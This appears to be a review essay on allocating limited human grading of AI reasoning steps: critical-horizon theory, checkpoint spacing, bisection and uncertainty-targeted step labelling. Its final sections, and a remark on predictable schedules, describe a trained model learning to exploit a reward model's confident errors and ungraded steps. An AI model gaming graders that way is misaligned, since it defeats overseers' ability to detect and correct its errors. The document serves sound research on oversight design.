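An overall score may contain more information about the end of an output than about the beginning. If so, an overseer who has time to grade only a few steps should choose those about which the overall score is least informative. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) works this out by treating a reasoning chain like a production line that tests only the finished product, and asks how early a fault can occur and still be found with the help of the final test.

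### How the signal from an early step fades

Suppose that after every step the work is either on track or off track, and it passes if it is on track at the end. Each new step has an 8% chance of switching the work from one condition to the other, because the model sometimes makes a mistake and sometimes recovers from one. If one output is on track after step 1 and another is off track, their chances of being on track after step 2 are 92% and 8%, a gap of 84 percentage points. Each further step multiplies the gap by 0.84, so after step 20 it is only 3.6 points.

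Emadi measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by their *χ²-divergence*, $\sum (P-Q)^2/Q$, which depends on the square of such gaps. The *contraction rate* $\eta$ is the largest fraction of this divergence that can remain after one step. It is 1 if a step loses nothing and 0 if a step erases all information about the past. In the example, $\eta$ is $0.84^2$, or about 0.7. With a 4% chance of switching, it would be $0.92^2$, or about 0.85.

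Now compare two hypotheses about step $t$ of $H$, that it is sound and that it contains an error. Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the resulting conditions of the work just after the step. There are $H-t$ steps still to come, so at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ of the divergence is left in the outcome. To tell the hypotheses apart from $n$ outcomes, a learner therefore needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad H-t \le \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)} .$$

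(The exact version also has a factor for how often the learner may be wrong.) The right-hand side of the second inequality is the *critical horizon*. Beyond it, the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with the distance to the end.

In the running example, 110 hours is enough time for 1,100 overall scores. Suppose the work is on track 72% of the time after a sound step and 50% of the time after a faulty one, which makes $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. The horizon is then about 33 steps for $\eta = 0.85$, which covers all of a 20-step output. For $\eta = 0.7$ it is 15 steps, so step 5, which has 15 steps after it, is just inside, and steps 1 to 4 are outside.

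Needing exponentially many overall scores is less of a problem over 20 steps than it sounds. With $\eta = 0.7$, step 1 needs about 4,400 scores, four times what the budget allows, but the first step of a 100-step agent run would need about 10 quadrillion. Doubling the number of scores extends the horizon by only about two steps at $\eta = 0.7$ and four at 0.85.

The theorem shows that a step must be inside the horizon for outcomes to be enough. It doesn't show that outcomes are enough for every step inside the horizon, although Emadi sometimes writes as if it did. At a distance of 15 steps, the pass rates in the example differ by about 1.5 points. This is one standard error for a pass rate measured on 1,100 outputs, so a learner could easily mistake the difference for chance. Requiring a difference of two standard errors shortens the horizon from 15 steps to 11.

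### Does a faded step still matter?

A step that hardly changes the pass rate might not seem worth grading. Whether it is depends on why the signal faded.

If the model often recovers from its mistakes, an early mistake rarely causes the output to fail. Grading early steps is then mainly useful when the reasoning itself matters, as in a proof, where every step must be valid.

The signal also fades if later steps introduce new errors. Suppose the model never recovers from an error and each step has a 30% chance of a fresh one, which also gives $\eta = 0.7$. An error at step 1 now always makes the output fail, but only about one output in 1,250 passes anyway, so a fail is almost no evidence about step 1. If training makes the later steps more reliable, step 1 will start to decide many outcomes, so early steps are worth grading in this case even though they have little effect on the current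 pass rate. With a 5% chance of error per step, $\eta$ is 0.95 and the horizon is 105 steps, so overall scores could in principle cover all 20 steps.

### Evenly spaced checkpoints

An overseer can shorten the distance between a step and the judgment used to assess it by adding *checkpoints*, which are judgments of the state of the work partway through. The decay starts again after each checkpoint, so an earlier step's effect only has to be visible at the next checkpoint, not at the end. Steps at the start of the longest gap are the hardest to assess. With $m$ checkpoints in $H$ steps, the longest gap is at least $\lceil H/(m+1)\rceil$, and even spacing achieves this minimum. Even spacing is therefore best in the worst case if every step blurs the signal equally. For example, three evenly spaced checkpoints in 20 steps would come after steps 5, 10 and 15.

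Emadi also gives a lower bound on the total grading effort. The table applies it to the running example, with $\Delta^2 = 0.2$, 6 minutes for each overall score and an assumed 4 minutes for each checkpoint. The hours are the minimum needed to settle one question about the hardest step, not the time needed to train a model.

| Checkpoints per output | Longest gap | Hours, η = 0.7 | Hours, η = 0.85 |
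|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 627 | 12.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 29.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 2 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 19 | 1 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Most of the saving comes from the first checkpoint, and checkpoints after the third add little or nothing. Longer outputs need more checkpoints, and the number has to grow almost in proportion to length because collecting more outputs extends the horizon only logarithmically. If 1,100 outputs give a horizon of 15 steps, for example, a 200-step agent run needs at least 13 checkpoints.

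Because some steps can blur the signal more than others, Emadi measures a gap between checkpoints by the sum of $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ over its steps instead of by the number of steps. This sum must stay below about $\ln(n\Delta^2)$, which is 5.4 here. A greedy rule that places each checkpoint as far from the last as this limit allows gives the fewest checkpoints. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5 for the first eight steps of an output, where the model is choosing an approach, and 0.9 for the other twelve. Seven of the early steps add up to 4.9 and eight add up to 5.5, so the only checkpoint needed goes after step 7.

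The greedy rule minimises the number of checkpoints, but it doesn't necessarily put a given number of them in the best positions. In this example, with a checkpoint after step 7, the hardest step needs at least 640 outputs. Moving the checkpoint to after step 5 splits the loss almost equally between the two parts and lowers that figure to 160. An overseer who has already decided to use one checkpoint should therefore put it after step 5.

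These checkpoints also differ from the step grades in the running example, because a checkpoint has to show whether the work so far is on track. An overseer who checks only whether step 10 of the class-average solution follows from step 9 would pass step 10, but a checkpoint there should fail because of the error at step 7. The even-spacing result therefore doesn't apply directly to an overseer who gives every fifth step a quick local grade.

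A fixed schedule has the same weakness as grading every tenth response: the model can predict it. To keep the even spacing but make the positions unpredictable, the overseer can wait until the output is finished, pick one of the first five steps at random, and grade that step and every fifth step after it. Each step then has a one-in-five chance of being graded, which is the probability used in importance weighting.

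### What the numerical tests covered

Emadi tested the decay, the horizon and the even spacing only on artificial chains. In ten-state chains with a chosen $\eta$, the divergence decayed exactly as the formula predicts, but Emadi had built the chains so that the bound would hold with equality. In a more informative test, with 1,000 outcomes per hypothesis and $\eta = 0.7$, accuracy at telling the hypotheses apart was 89% one step from the end and fell to chance at about 23 steps, a little short of the predicted horizon of 26.

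The spacing test used 20-step chains with three checkpoints. The worst-case error was 0.41 with checkpoints after steps 5, 10 and 15, and between 0.69 and 0.77 for three other schedules, one of which was a single random draw. The longest gap in each of those three was 11 or 14 steps, so the test shows that long gaps are harmful but not how much a slightly uneven schedule would increase the error.

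The paper does use real model outputs on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but for other questions, such as how much a learner gains from many attempts at the same problem. Sixteen attempts reduced the noise only as much as 2.2 independent ones would, because their outcomes had a correlation of about 0.49. I doubt this limits an overseer who wants the pass rate from one particular point. Separate samples from the same point are independent once that point is fixed, and the measured correlation presumably arises because some problems are easier than others.

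In the other GSM8K result, which is more relevant to where to grade, eight of 50 solutions got the wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps were marked correct. Six of those eight had every step marked correct. An automatic check marked the steps by whether the calculations were consistent, so it could not detect when the model had set up the problem wrongly. If an overseer's grades for individual steps also miss setup errors, choosing better positions won't help catch them.

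### How far the theory applies to reasoning

The theorem assumes a *Markov chain on abstract states*. An abstract state is a summary of the work so far, such as "on track" or "minor error", and the chance of each next state must depend only on the current one. A proof can easily violate this assumption. For example, if step 18 uses a lemma from step 3, the state "on track" omits information about the lemma that can affect the next state.

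Emadi replies that one can always refine the summary until the rule holds. But the finest summary is the full text, and with that summary, outputs that diverge never share a state again. Different histories then need not become harder to tell apart, so $\eta$ can be 1 and the bound is vacuous. The theorem is therefore informative only if some summary is both coarse and complete.

The theorem also has a version for summaries that are slightly wrong, but its guarantee is much weaker. If each step's probabilities are off by at most $\delta$, the bound on how far apart the outcome distributions can be grows by $2(H-t)\delta$. For step 4 of our 20 steps, with $\eta=0.7$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this added term is 0.032, which is larger than the 0.018 signal it is added to, although Emadi calls such penalties typically negligible. At a 10% error rate, the theorem then guarantees only that the learner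 needs at least 16 outcomes, though the true number may be in the thousands.

The contraction rate $\eta$ is also unknown. Emadi suggests estimating it by sampling continuations from different partial solutions and measuring how much they overlap, but reports no value for a language model. This method gives an upper limit on $\eta$, which makes the horizon look longer than it is. In an illustration with three states ("on track", "minor error" and "fatal error"), Emadi uses the limit $\eta \le 0.7$ to get a horizon of 32 steps for a million outcomes. The illustration's transition probabilities imply that the divergence is eventually multiplied by 0.36 at each step, which gives a horizon of about 11 steps.

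My main reservation is that the proof uses only the list of passes and fails, although the learner in the model can also read the outputs. If it can recognise whether work is on track, 1,100 outputs of 20 steps contain about 21,000 transitions, enough for it to learn that work switches between on track and off track only 8% of the time. It can also observe that work which ends on track passes. It can then conclude, without any step grades, that being on track after step 1 is better than being off track, even though step 1 is well beyond the supposed horizon. Jia and colleagues could learn from totals in a similar way when different outputs pass through the same states.

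A real reward model is somewhere in between. It reads the text but has to learn what "on track" looks like, and step grades may be the best way to teach it. Signal decay is therefore a good reason to suspect that overall scores are weak evidence about early steps. Emadi also proposes that signal decay explains why value networks trained on outcomes can end up predicting nearly the same value at every early step. That is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring $\eta$.

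### Segments of unequal length

Even spacing is also best in a different theory, where the overseer gives a thumbs up or down to each segment of an output. Du and colleagues had studied equal segments and left unequal ones as an open question. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for problems where each step's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The learner sees the finished output, chooses where to cut it, and then gets one verdict per segment.

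Let $\ell_i$ be the length of segment $i$ and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward a step can have. The main part of the regret bound grows with the square root of

$$\sum_i \left(e^{\ell_i r_{\max}} + 2 + e^{-\ell_i r_{\max}}\right).$$

Each term comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid, where a verdict gives little information. The terms grow faster and faster with segment length, so one long segment adds more to the sum than several short ones take away. For a fixed number of segments, the sum is smallest when all have the same length. With 20 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, four segments of 5 steps give a sum of 57, while segments of 2, 2, 2 and 14 steps give 1,114, which makes this factor in the regret bound 4.4 times as large. Milder differences in length have little effect. For example, lengths of 3, 4, 6 and 7 raise the factor by less than 15%.

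The bound depends only on a segment's length because it assumes that every step might have the largest possible reward, so fourteen routine steps count as much as fourteen decisive ones. If the features showed which stretches were routine, a learner might do better to put those in one long segment and divide the rest into short ones. Liu and colleagues say that a better algorithm or analysis might benefit from such divisions, but they leave this as an open problem and have no lower bound that would rule it out.

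In simulated 24-step episodes with four or six segments, regret was lowest for equal segments and generally rose as the lengths became more uneven. But each run used the same cuts in every episode, for computational convenience, so these experiments didn't test whether adapting the cuts to the output would lower regret.

Liu and colleagues prove that when an overseer reports noisy sums, the worst-case regret over $K$ outputs is of order $d\sqrt{HK}$ regardless of the number of segments, ignoring logarithms and terms that don't grow with $K$. Their matching upper and lower bounds close the gap in the earlier analysis for the hardest problems with $d$ features. Finer grades may still help on easier problems, such as 20 unrelated choices.

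Both theories assume that all steps are alike, so they lead to grading plans that treat them alike. Even spacing is a sensible default when the overseer knows nothing about an output's structure, but overseers often know something about it.

### Finding the first error by halving

If a solution is known to be wrong, an overseer can find its first error by *bisection*. In a 20-step solution, they check whether the first 10 steps are all correct. If they are, the first error is in steps 11 to 20; otherwise, it is in steps 1 to 10. The overseer then keeps halving the remaining range until one step is left. This takes at most five checks, and an average of 4.4 if the first error is equally likely to be at any step.

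The class-average solution has 14 steps. A check after step 7 fails, and checks after steps 4, 5 and 6 pass, so these four checks locate the error at step 7.

Each check covers everything up to that point, however, and this can cost more than it saves:

| Method | Steps checked on average, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Read from the start and stop at the first error | 10.5 |
| Bisection, remembering which steps one has already checked | 13.4 |
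| Bisection, checking again from the start each time | 44.2 |

Bisection saves time only if the overseer can judge a partial solution without grading every step in it, for example by comparing an intermediate result with a known value or running a test on half-finished code. An overseer who had to grade each of the first 10 steps to approve them would already have found any error there. For a 20-step solution, each check must take less than about 2.4 times as long as grading one step. For 200 steps, the limit is about 13 times, so bisection is more promising for long agent runs than for short proofs.

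Bisection suits automatic checks particularly well. For a 20-step output, restarting the model eight times at each point bisection checks requires at most 40 overall scores, compared with 160 for restarting from every step. But the success rate from a given point is a noisy measure of whether the work so far is right, because the model can fail after correct work or recover from a mistake.

In any version of the search, one wrong verdict sends it into the wrong half. If each check is right 90% of the time, all five are right only 59% of the time. The search can also miss the first error if the model recovers from it. Suppose the model makes an error at step 4, repairs it at step 8 and makes another at step 15. A check that only compares the current result with a known value will pass at step 10, so the search moves to later steps and ends at step 15.

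### Grading where the model has a choice

An overseer can also save effort by skipping steps where a grade would not change what the model does. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates this with two small problems. In both, the learner knows where each action leads but incurs a penalty for seeing the action's reward.

In *Late Fork*, the learner passes through several states with only one available action and then reaches a fork with two. It has to take the earlier actions whatever their rewards are, so it should request grades only at the fork. In *Early Fork*, the choice comes first and each branch continues for several steps. All the rewards on a branch count towards the choice, so the learner should request grades everywhere.

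*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2016) expresses the same idea as the value of information, which is how much better a learner would do if it knew a particular reward. Suppose there are two ways to write a step. The first is right 60% of the time, and the second is right either 40% or 70% of the time, with equal chances. A learner that doesn't know which will choose the first way and be right 60% of the time. One that knows will choose the better way in each case and average 65%. The information is therefore worth 0.05 correct steps per output, or 50 over 1,000 outputs. If there is only one way to write the step, the information is worth nothing. One of the paper's rules makes the number of queries proportional to this value and to the number of episodes left, and inversely proportional to the price of a query.

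Grading only the steps that involve a real choice can save a lot of time. If only three of 20 steps do, grading those three takes 5 minutes per output, and the running example's budget covers 1,320 outputs. Grading three random steps would take just as long but include an average of only 0.45 steps that involve a real choice.

Experiments by Schulze and Evans suggest that the advantage shrinks as the information gets more use. They compared a planner that simulates the value of each query with a simple rule that queries every action's reward the first few times. With 30 episodes, the planner earned more on all four fork problems, though on one by only 23.8 to 23.7. With 50 episodes, the simple rule earned more on all four, once by 42.9 to 32.9. An unnecessary query lowers earnings once, while knowing the better branch raises them in every later episode. The planner also probably ran short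 of computation on the longer problems, because its computing allowance stayed the same.

A language model can still have a choice about how to do a step that every solution needs in some form. Every solution to the class-average problem has to compute the total, but the model can do so by plain multiplication or by the faulty rearrangement. One way to look for such choices is to sample several continuations from the same point and see whether they differ in substance. This uses the model's time rather than the overseer's. It will miss a step that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, and for such a step the overseer may need to write a correction as well as a grade.

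In the Early Fork example, a model commits to a method at step 3 and spends the rest of the output carrying it out. Grading step 3 alone may give the overseer little evidence about whether the method was good. But the overseer doesn't need a separate grade for every later step, because the choice of method depends only on their combined result. Overall scores for a few outputs that use each method may be enough.

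The fork rule is for improving a model's choices. But an overseer who wants to measure how often the model makes errors has to grade the unavoidable steps too, since an error there counts as much as any other.

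## Does grading the steps a model is unsure about beat grading random ones?

An overseer who can't tell which steps of an output matter most can use *uncertainty targeting*, which means grading where the current model's prediction of the grade is least certain. This has beaten random selection in experiments that chose whole solutions and used another model as the overseer. There is much less evidence that it works better for choosing single steps, and it can fail in ways that random grading can't.

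### Asking when the checkers disagree

The theory is clearest in the simple problem where one of $N$ experts is always right and the learner follows the majority of those that have made no observed mistake. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the survivors, less than half, dissents. If the dissenters are right, the learner makes a mistake, but a query would then discard everyone else and lower the bound on future mistakes by $\log_2(1/a)$. The learner can therefore afford that many mistakes, on average, before it asks. Castro and colleagues accordingly set the probability of a query to

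$$q = \frac{1}{\log_2(1/a)} .$$

The learner always requests the label when the survivors split evenly, half the time when a quarter of them disagree with the rest, and about 10% of the time when one in 1,000 does. It never requests the label when they all agree. Its expected number of mistakes is still at most $\log_2 N$, the same bound as for a learner that sees every label.

When every expert makes mistakes, the learner weights them by their past performance, as in label-efficient prediction. Let $A$ be the share of the total weight on experts that would pass the current response, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate. The query rule is

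$$q = \min\{4A(1-A) + \eta/3,\; 1\}.$$

For the developer with 1,000 checkers and 10,000 responses, the best learning rate is about 0.074. At that rate, the learner always requests a grade when the weight is evenly split, 38% of the time when it is split 90 to 10, and 2.5% of the time when the checkers are unanimous. The learner still has to divide each observed loss by $q$ before using it to update the weights.

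The expected regret over $n$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{n\ln N/2}$, or 186 in this example, however the environment generates the outcomes. This is the standard bound for a learner that sees every label. (The earlier figure of 372 for that learner comes from a looser analysis.) The rule doesn't cap the number of queries, so it can exceed a fixed budget. If the checkers keep disagreeing, the learner may query nearly every response.

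It needs far fewer labels if one expert is clearly the best, meaning that in every round, given everything that has happened so far, this expert's expected loss is lower than each other expert's by at least $\Delta$. The expected number of labels is then of order $\sqrt n/\Delta^2$, ignoring logarithms. Castro and colleagues also prove a version in which the best expert may do badly at first.

However, the constants in the bound are large. With 1,000 checkers and a best checker that is 10 percentage points more accurate than the rest, the bound for 10,000 responses is about 790,000 labels. It drops below one label per response only after about 134 million responses. Results were more encouraging in a simulation where the task was to find a cutoff on a line, with 225 candidate cutoffs as the experts. Over 50,000 rounds, the selective learner collected far fewer labels than one that saw every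 label, and its regret was only slightly higher.

This theory doesn't fully describe the training of a process reward model. An error that all 1,000 checkers miss adds nothing to regret, and finding it wouldn't change their relative weights. But a process reward model can learn to recognise an error it used to miss, so the steps on which all the predictions agree may still be worth grading.

### Two reasons to be unsure

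A process reward model may be unsure about a step because it was trained on too few similar ones. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, and more grades reduce it. The model may also be unsure because the step is ambiguous and even good graders disagree about it. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which remains however many grades are collected. Step 9 of the class-average solution, the remark about calculators, is probably an example of aleatoric uncertainty. After training on a thousand grades of similar remarks, a model might still correctly predict a 60% chance of a pass.

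The usual way to separate the two is to train several predictors and compare them. If they all predict 60%, they have probably learned that the step is ambiguous. If half predict 20% and half predict 100%, the average is also 60%, but the predictors disagree, and a grade would help settle which are right. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) gets a similar measure from a single process reward model by scoring the same step several times with random parts of the network switched off.

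### How ActPRM chooses solutions

ActPRM, a method from Duan and colleagues, is the most direct test of choosing which steps to label by how unsure the model is about them. Its process reward model is a 7-billion-parameter language model with a set of small classifiers, or *heads*, in place of the usual output layer. The heads share the rest of the network, and each predicts whether a step is right. They start from different random weights, and a penalty for moving far from those weights helps keep them different. Accuracy rose with the number of heads up to about 32.

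The method works through the unlabelled solutions in batches:

1. Predict every step with every head, and take the mean and standard deviation of the predictions.
2. Call a step uncertain if the mean is between 5% and 95%, or if the standard deviation is above 0.005.
3. Find the first step whose mean is below 50%, which is the first predicted error.
4. If any step up to and including that one is uncertain, send the whole solution for labelling. If there is no predicted error, check all the steps.
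5. Train on the new labels and ignore the other solutions.

The labeller is QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, which reads a solution in order and stops at the first error. Suppose the process reward model gives steps 1 to 6 of the class-average solution a 99% chance of being right and step 7 an 80% chance, with almost no disagreement among the heads. Step 7 is uncertain, so the whole solution goes to QwQ-32B. If the model instead gave step 7 a 98% chance and was as certain about the later steps, the solution would not be labelled.

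The rule selects any solution with at least one uncertain step, so it favours long solutions. If each step had an independent 10% chance of being uncertain, the rule would select 41% of five-step solutions and 88% of 20-step ones.

### ActPRM against random selection

Duan and colleagues first used a pool of 100,000 solutions to different problems. They tested the trained models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error in a solution. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

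ActPRM scored 0.673 after labelling half the solutions in the pool, which matched training on all of them. It beat random selection with the same number of labels by 3.3 points. By the end of the pool, it had labelled 62.5% of the solutions and scored 0.680, slightly better than training on all of them. Using both kinds of uncertainty worked better than using either alone.

The random baseline in this test was the full-data run, measured at intermediate points. Since the data were in random order, the first half of the run used a random half of the data. Duan and colleagues chose the two thresholds from 12 combinations based on their ProcessBench scores, which favours the reported curve. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection, so the choice of thresholds can't explain the whole advantage.

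They then applied the trained model to 1,061,763 new solutions. It selected 563,030 of them, or 53%, and further training on these raised the ProcessBench score to 0.750. The best earlier model of the same size had scored 0.743, and the labeller scores 0.816. In a more controlled comparison, they started from the same model and trained it on either 256,000 of the selected solutions or 256,000 random ones from the full pool. Training on the selected solutions gave consistently better results.

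Duan and colleagues also report beating that earlier model with about 20% of its labelling cost, but most of this saving came from judging each solution once instead of four times. By their estimates, the earlier project had a model judge each of 690,000 solutions four times, while ActPRM had about 624,000 judged once. Labelling every solution in both of ActPRM's pools once would have cost about 42% as much as the earlier project's labelling. Selecting uncertain solutions reduced this to about 23%.

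Two limits of the ActPRM experiment matter more to the overseer in the running example than the exact margin. ActPRM selects solutions, and its labeller reads each one until the first error, so the experiment doesn't show whether an overseer should grade only the uncertain steps. The experiment also used no human graders. It counts its budget in solutions, but people may take longer to grade the solutions that confuse a model. If the selected solutions took twice as long to grade as random ones, reaching the same accuracy with half as many would save no time.

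### Convincing wrong answers

Even before ActPRM, researchers used models to choose which solutions to grade step by step. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues showed their labellers *convincing wrong answers*, which are solutions that the current process reward model rates highly but whose final answer is wrong. The reward model must be wrong about at least one step in each of them, unless the final answer was incorrectly marked wrong.

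This method is nearly the opposite of uncertainty targeting, because it looks for steps where the model is confident but wrong. It can find them only because an answer key provides an independent check. Where no such check exists, an overseer has to grade solutions to find the ones with these errors.

Human labels were too expensive for a controlled comparison, so Lightman and colleagues used their largest process reward model to label solutions for training smaller ones. A small selector model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For labelling, they chose 80% from the most convincing solutions with wrong answers and 20% from the most convincing of the rest, whether right or wrong. They estimated from the slopes of lines fitted to the results that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform labelling.

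That estimate is uncertain because it comes from comparing slopes, which doesn't directly measure how many labels each method needs to reach a given score. The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suspected that this set lacked variety because it included a fifth of all the candidates. Retraining the selector as labels came in should have helped, but the process was unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting models were no better.

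### Methods that choose single steps

In *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the model chooses individual steps to check. A verifier scores every step of a solution, and the largest drop between consecutive scores marks the predicted first error. The method then checks only that step and the one before it. If the earlier step passes and the later one fails, the prediction was right. If both pass, the first error comes later, and if both fail, it comes earlier.

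Suppose the scores for the class-average solution stay near 0.95 until step 6 and drop to 0.5 at step 7. Checking steps 6 and 7 confirms where the error is. Two steps chosen at random from the 14 would include step 7 only one time in seven.

*SAPO* checks a chosen point automatically by having the model finish the solution from there several times. The point passes if any attempt reaches the right answer. This took a third to a half as much computation as checking every step, and less than binary search. Neither comparison shows how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right steps. That would require a comparison with checking two random steps.

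A human version would take little time per output. In the running example, reading a 20-step output and grading two steps takes 4 minutes, so the budget covers 1,650 outputs. But a check in *SAPO*, like a checkpoint, covers all the work so far. Grades for steps 6 and 7 alone would show that step 7 is wrong, but not whether it is the first error.

Other methods use uncertainty to allocate computing power. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) runs more trial completions for steps whose quality is still unclear. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to a step verifier as the main use of computing power and decides where to make them.

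In *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a small model scores each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks the best. With one agent, this happened on 3.43% of steps, raised the share of solved tasks from 75.47% to 77.20%, and increased cost by 9%. The gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because the reported spread between runs was 1.4 points without the small model and 0.9 points with it.

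In their pilot, the model solved 75.0% of tasks with checks on every fifth step and 76.6% with checks only in the closing phase of the work, about 4% of steps. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference is suggestive at best. These checks improve a decision on the spot and produce no training labels. A step worth checking for that purpose may add little to a reward model's training, for example if it is an obvious mistake that the verifier already recognises.

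### Uncertain steps and unreliable grades

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, give a mathematical reason for preferring uncertain steps. If an ideal model would predict that a step is right with probability $p$, the expected squared size of the training update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.25 for a step at 50% and 0.0475 for one at 95%, so the expected squared update is about five times as large for the uncertain step.

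That holds when the labels are correct, but labels are often least reliable on the steps that are hardest to judge, and a model trained on wrong labels learns the wrong thing. As a rough guide, a label that is wrong less than about 28% of the time on a step with a 50% chance of being correct carries more statistical information than an error-free label on a step with a 95% chance. This is an original calculation that assumes the learner knows the error rate. Labels from careful human graders may well stay below 28% error, but automatic labels for difficult steps may not.

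Li and colleagues studied training data that labelled a step right if at least one of 16 attempts to finish the solution from there succeeded, so a step labelled right might well be wrong if only one attempt succeeded. When they kept a quarter of the solutions, choosing ones that mixed right and wrong steps gave the best results, choosing ones with the lowest success rates came second, and choosing at random came last. A score that favoured mixed solutions with reliable labels matched the full data set with 10% of the solutions, a relative improvement of 4.1% over random selection.

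The margin is small because random subsets already did well. The selection used existing labels, so it saved training time but no grading. An overseer who hasn't graded a solution yet doesn't know whether its steps are mixed.

*DC-W2S* (2026), a study of biological reasoning, selects individual steps by reliability alone. Training on roughly the most reliable 62% of the step labels gave nearly the same F1 score as training on all of them, while training on only the unreliable ones did much worse. This doesn't contradict ActPRM, because the labels in *DC-W2S* were weak. When labels are poor, it can help to avoid the hard steps or have a better grader check them.

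### What a targeted sample misses

Targeting also causes problems because of the steps it leaves out. Suppose a model has written 10,000 steps and the overseer has time to grade 1,000. The process reward model rates 8,000 of the steps as right with high confidence, but 160 of these (2%) are wrong. It is unsure about the other 2,000, and 600 of these (30%) are wrong.

If all the grades go to uncertain steps, the overseer finds 300 errors on average, compared with 76 for random grading. But none of the 300 are among the 160 *confident errors*. The process reward model gets no grades on those steps, so nothing directly corrects its scores for them, and they aren't selected for grading next time either.

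The graded steps also have a higher error rate than the work as a whole, 30% compared with 7.6%, so a developer who reported the first figure would overstate the model's error rate about four times. The same bias can affect training. Lightman and colleagues said that their human-labelled solutions were so heavily biased towards wrong answers that training an outcome reward model on them alone would be problematic.

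One remedy for both problems is to combine a *minimum random query rate*, which gives every step some chance of being graded, with importance weights. Suppose each confident step has a 5% chance of being graded and each uncertain step has a 30% chance. On average, the overseer grades 400 confident steps and finds 8 errors, and grades 600 uncertain steps and finds 180. Importance weighting divides each error count by the chance that those steps were graded, which gives $8/0.05 + 180/0.3 = 760$ errors, the correct total.

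| Chance for a confident step | Chance for an uncertain step | Confident errors found | Uncertain errors found | Standard error of the estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 | 300 | no valid estimate |
| 2% | 42% | 3.2 | 252 | 0.93 points |
| 5% | 30% | 8 | 180 | 0.67 points |
| 10% | 10% | 16 | 60 | 0.83 points |

All four plans use 1,000 grades on average. When every step has at least a 5% chance of being graded, the overseer finds 112 fewer errors than with pure targeting, but can catch errors in steps the model was confident about. This plan also estimates the overall error rate better than random grading does. With a 2% minimum, the estimate is worse than with random grading, because each error found in a confident step counts as 50 errors.

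The rule of Castro and colleagues sets such a minimum through the term $\eta/3$. This minimum also limits how much one grade can change a checker's weight. If a checker is wrong on a response that had only the minimum chance of being queried, its weight falls by 95%, compared with 7% if the query was certain. ActPRM has no minimum. A solution that passes both thresholds has no chance of being labelled, so importance weights can't correct for its absence.

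The overseer's mistakes matter more under this remedy. If the overseer misjudges 2% of steps, the 400 confident steps will produce about 8 false alarms along with the 8 real errors, and the weighted estimate of confident errors will be about 314 instead of 160. Rechecking the 16 or so steps marked wrong would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work.

The minimum also has to cover outputs in which the model is confident about every step. Adding a few random grades only to outputs that the overseer has already opened for an uncertain step would save the 2 minutes of reading a new output, but confident errors in the other outputs would have no chance of being found.

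### Poor first guesses and repeated difficulties

Targeting relies on the model's confidence being roughly right. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 95% of the steps it rates as 95% likely to be correct are correct. A process reward model trained on a few hundred grades may be poorly calibrated, and if it is overconfident, targeting will miss many of the steps the model most needs to learn about.

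The simplest protection is to grade at random first and start targeting later. ActPRM probably does something like this by accident, because heads with random weights are unlikely to be 95% confident about any step, so most of the first solutions would be sent for labelling. Grading a random sample of confident steps also tests the calibration directly. In the example, finding 8 errors among 400 such steps gives an estimated error rate of 2%, give or take 0.7 percentage points, consistent with the claimed accuracy of at least 95%. Finding 60 errors would show that the threshold was far too lenient.

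The overseer needs to repeat the check as the model that writes the outputs changes. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that the predictions in *SAPO* were most accurate when the verifier and the model writing the solutions came from the same round of training. If the overseer picks steps according to the recorded chances, importance weights keep the estimated error rate right on average even when calibration is bad, but bad calibration makes the estimate noisier.

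The most uncertain steps may also resemble one another. If a model has trouble with one kind of rearrangement, the top of the list could contain a hundred examples of it, and the hundredth grade would add much less information than the first. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) addresses this in image labelling by drawing a random pool of images and choosing the most uncertain attributes only from that pool. In its example, the method draws 95 images with 39 attributes each and labels the 2,340 most uncertain of the 3,705 attributes, which takes the same number of labels as labelling 60 random images in full. The same comparison, with steps in place of attributes, would be a good test of uncertainty targeting for step grades.

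### When the trained model can predict the grading

A problem remains when a developer uses the grades to train the model that writes the outputs. If the overseer grades only the steps that a process reward model is unsure about, errors that the process reward model confidently scores as correct are never penalised. Training can then favour those errors over honest attempts that get uncertain scores, even if the model being trained has no information about the grading rule. *VeriGate* (2026) notes a closely related risk that models trained directly on a process reward model's scores can exploit its systematic flaws. It doesn't test selective grading, so how quickly a model would learn to avoid the kinds of steps that get graded is an open question.

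Suppose a shortcut in the working adds 0.2 points to the model's reward and a grade of "wrong" subtracts 1 point. If the overseer grades every step, taking the shortcut lowers the reward by 0.8 points. If the process reward model is confident in the shortcut and the overseer therefore never grades it, the shortcut raises the reward by 0.2. A 5% chance of a grade isn't enough by itself to remove the incentive, because the expected penalty is only 0.05 points and the shortcut still adds 0.15 on average.

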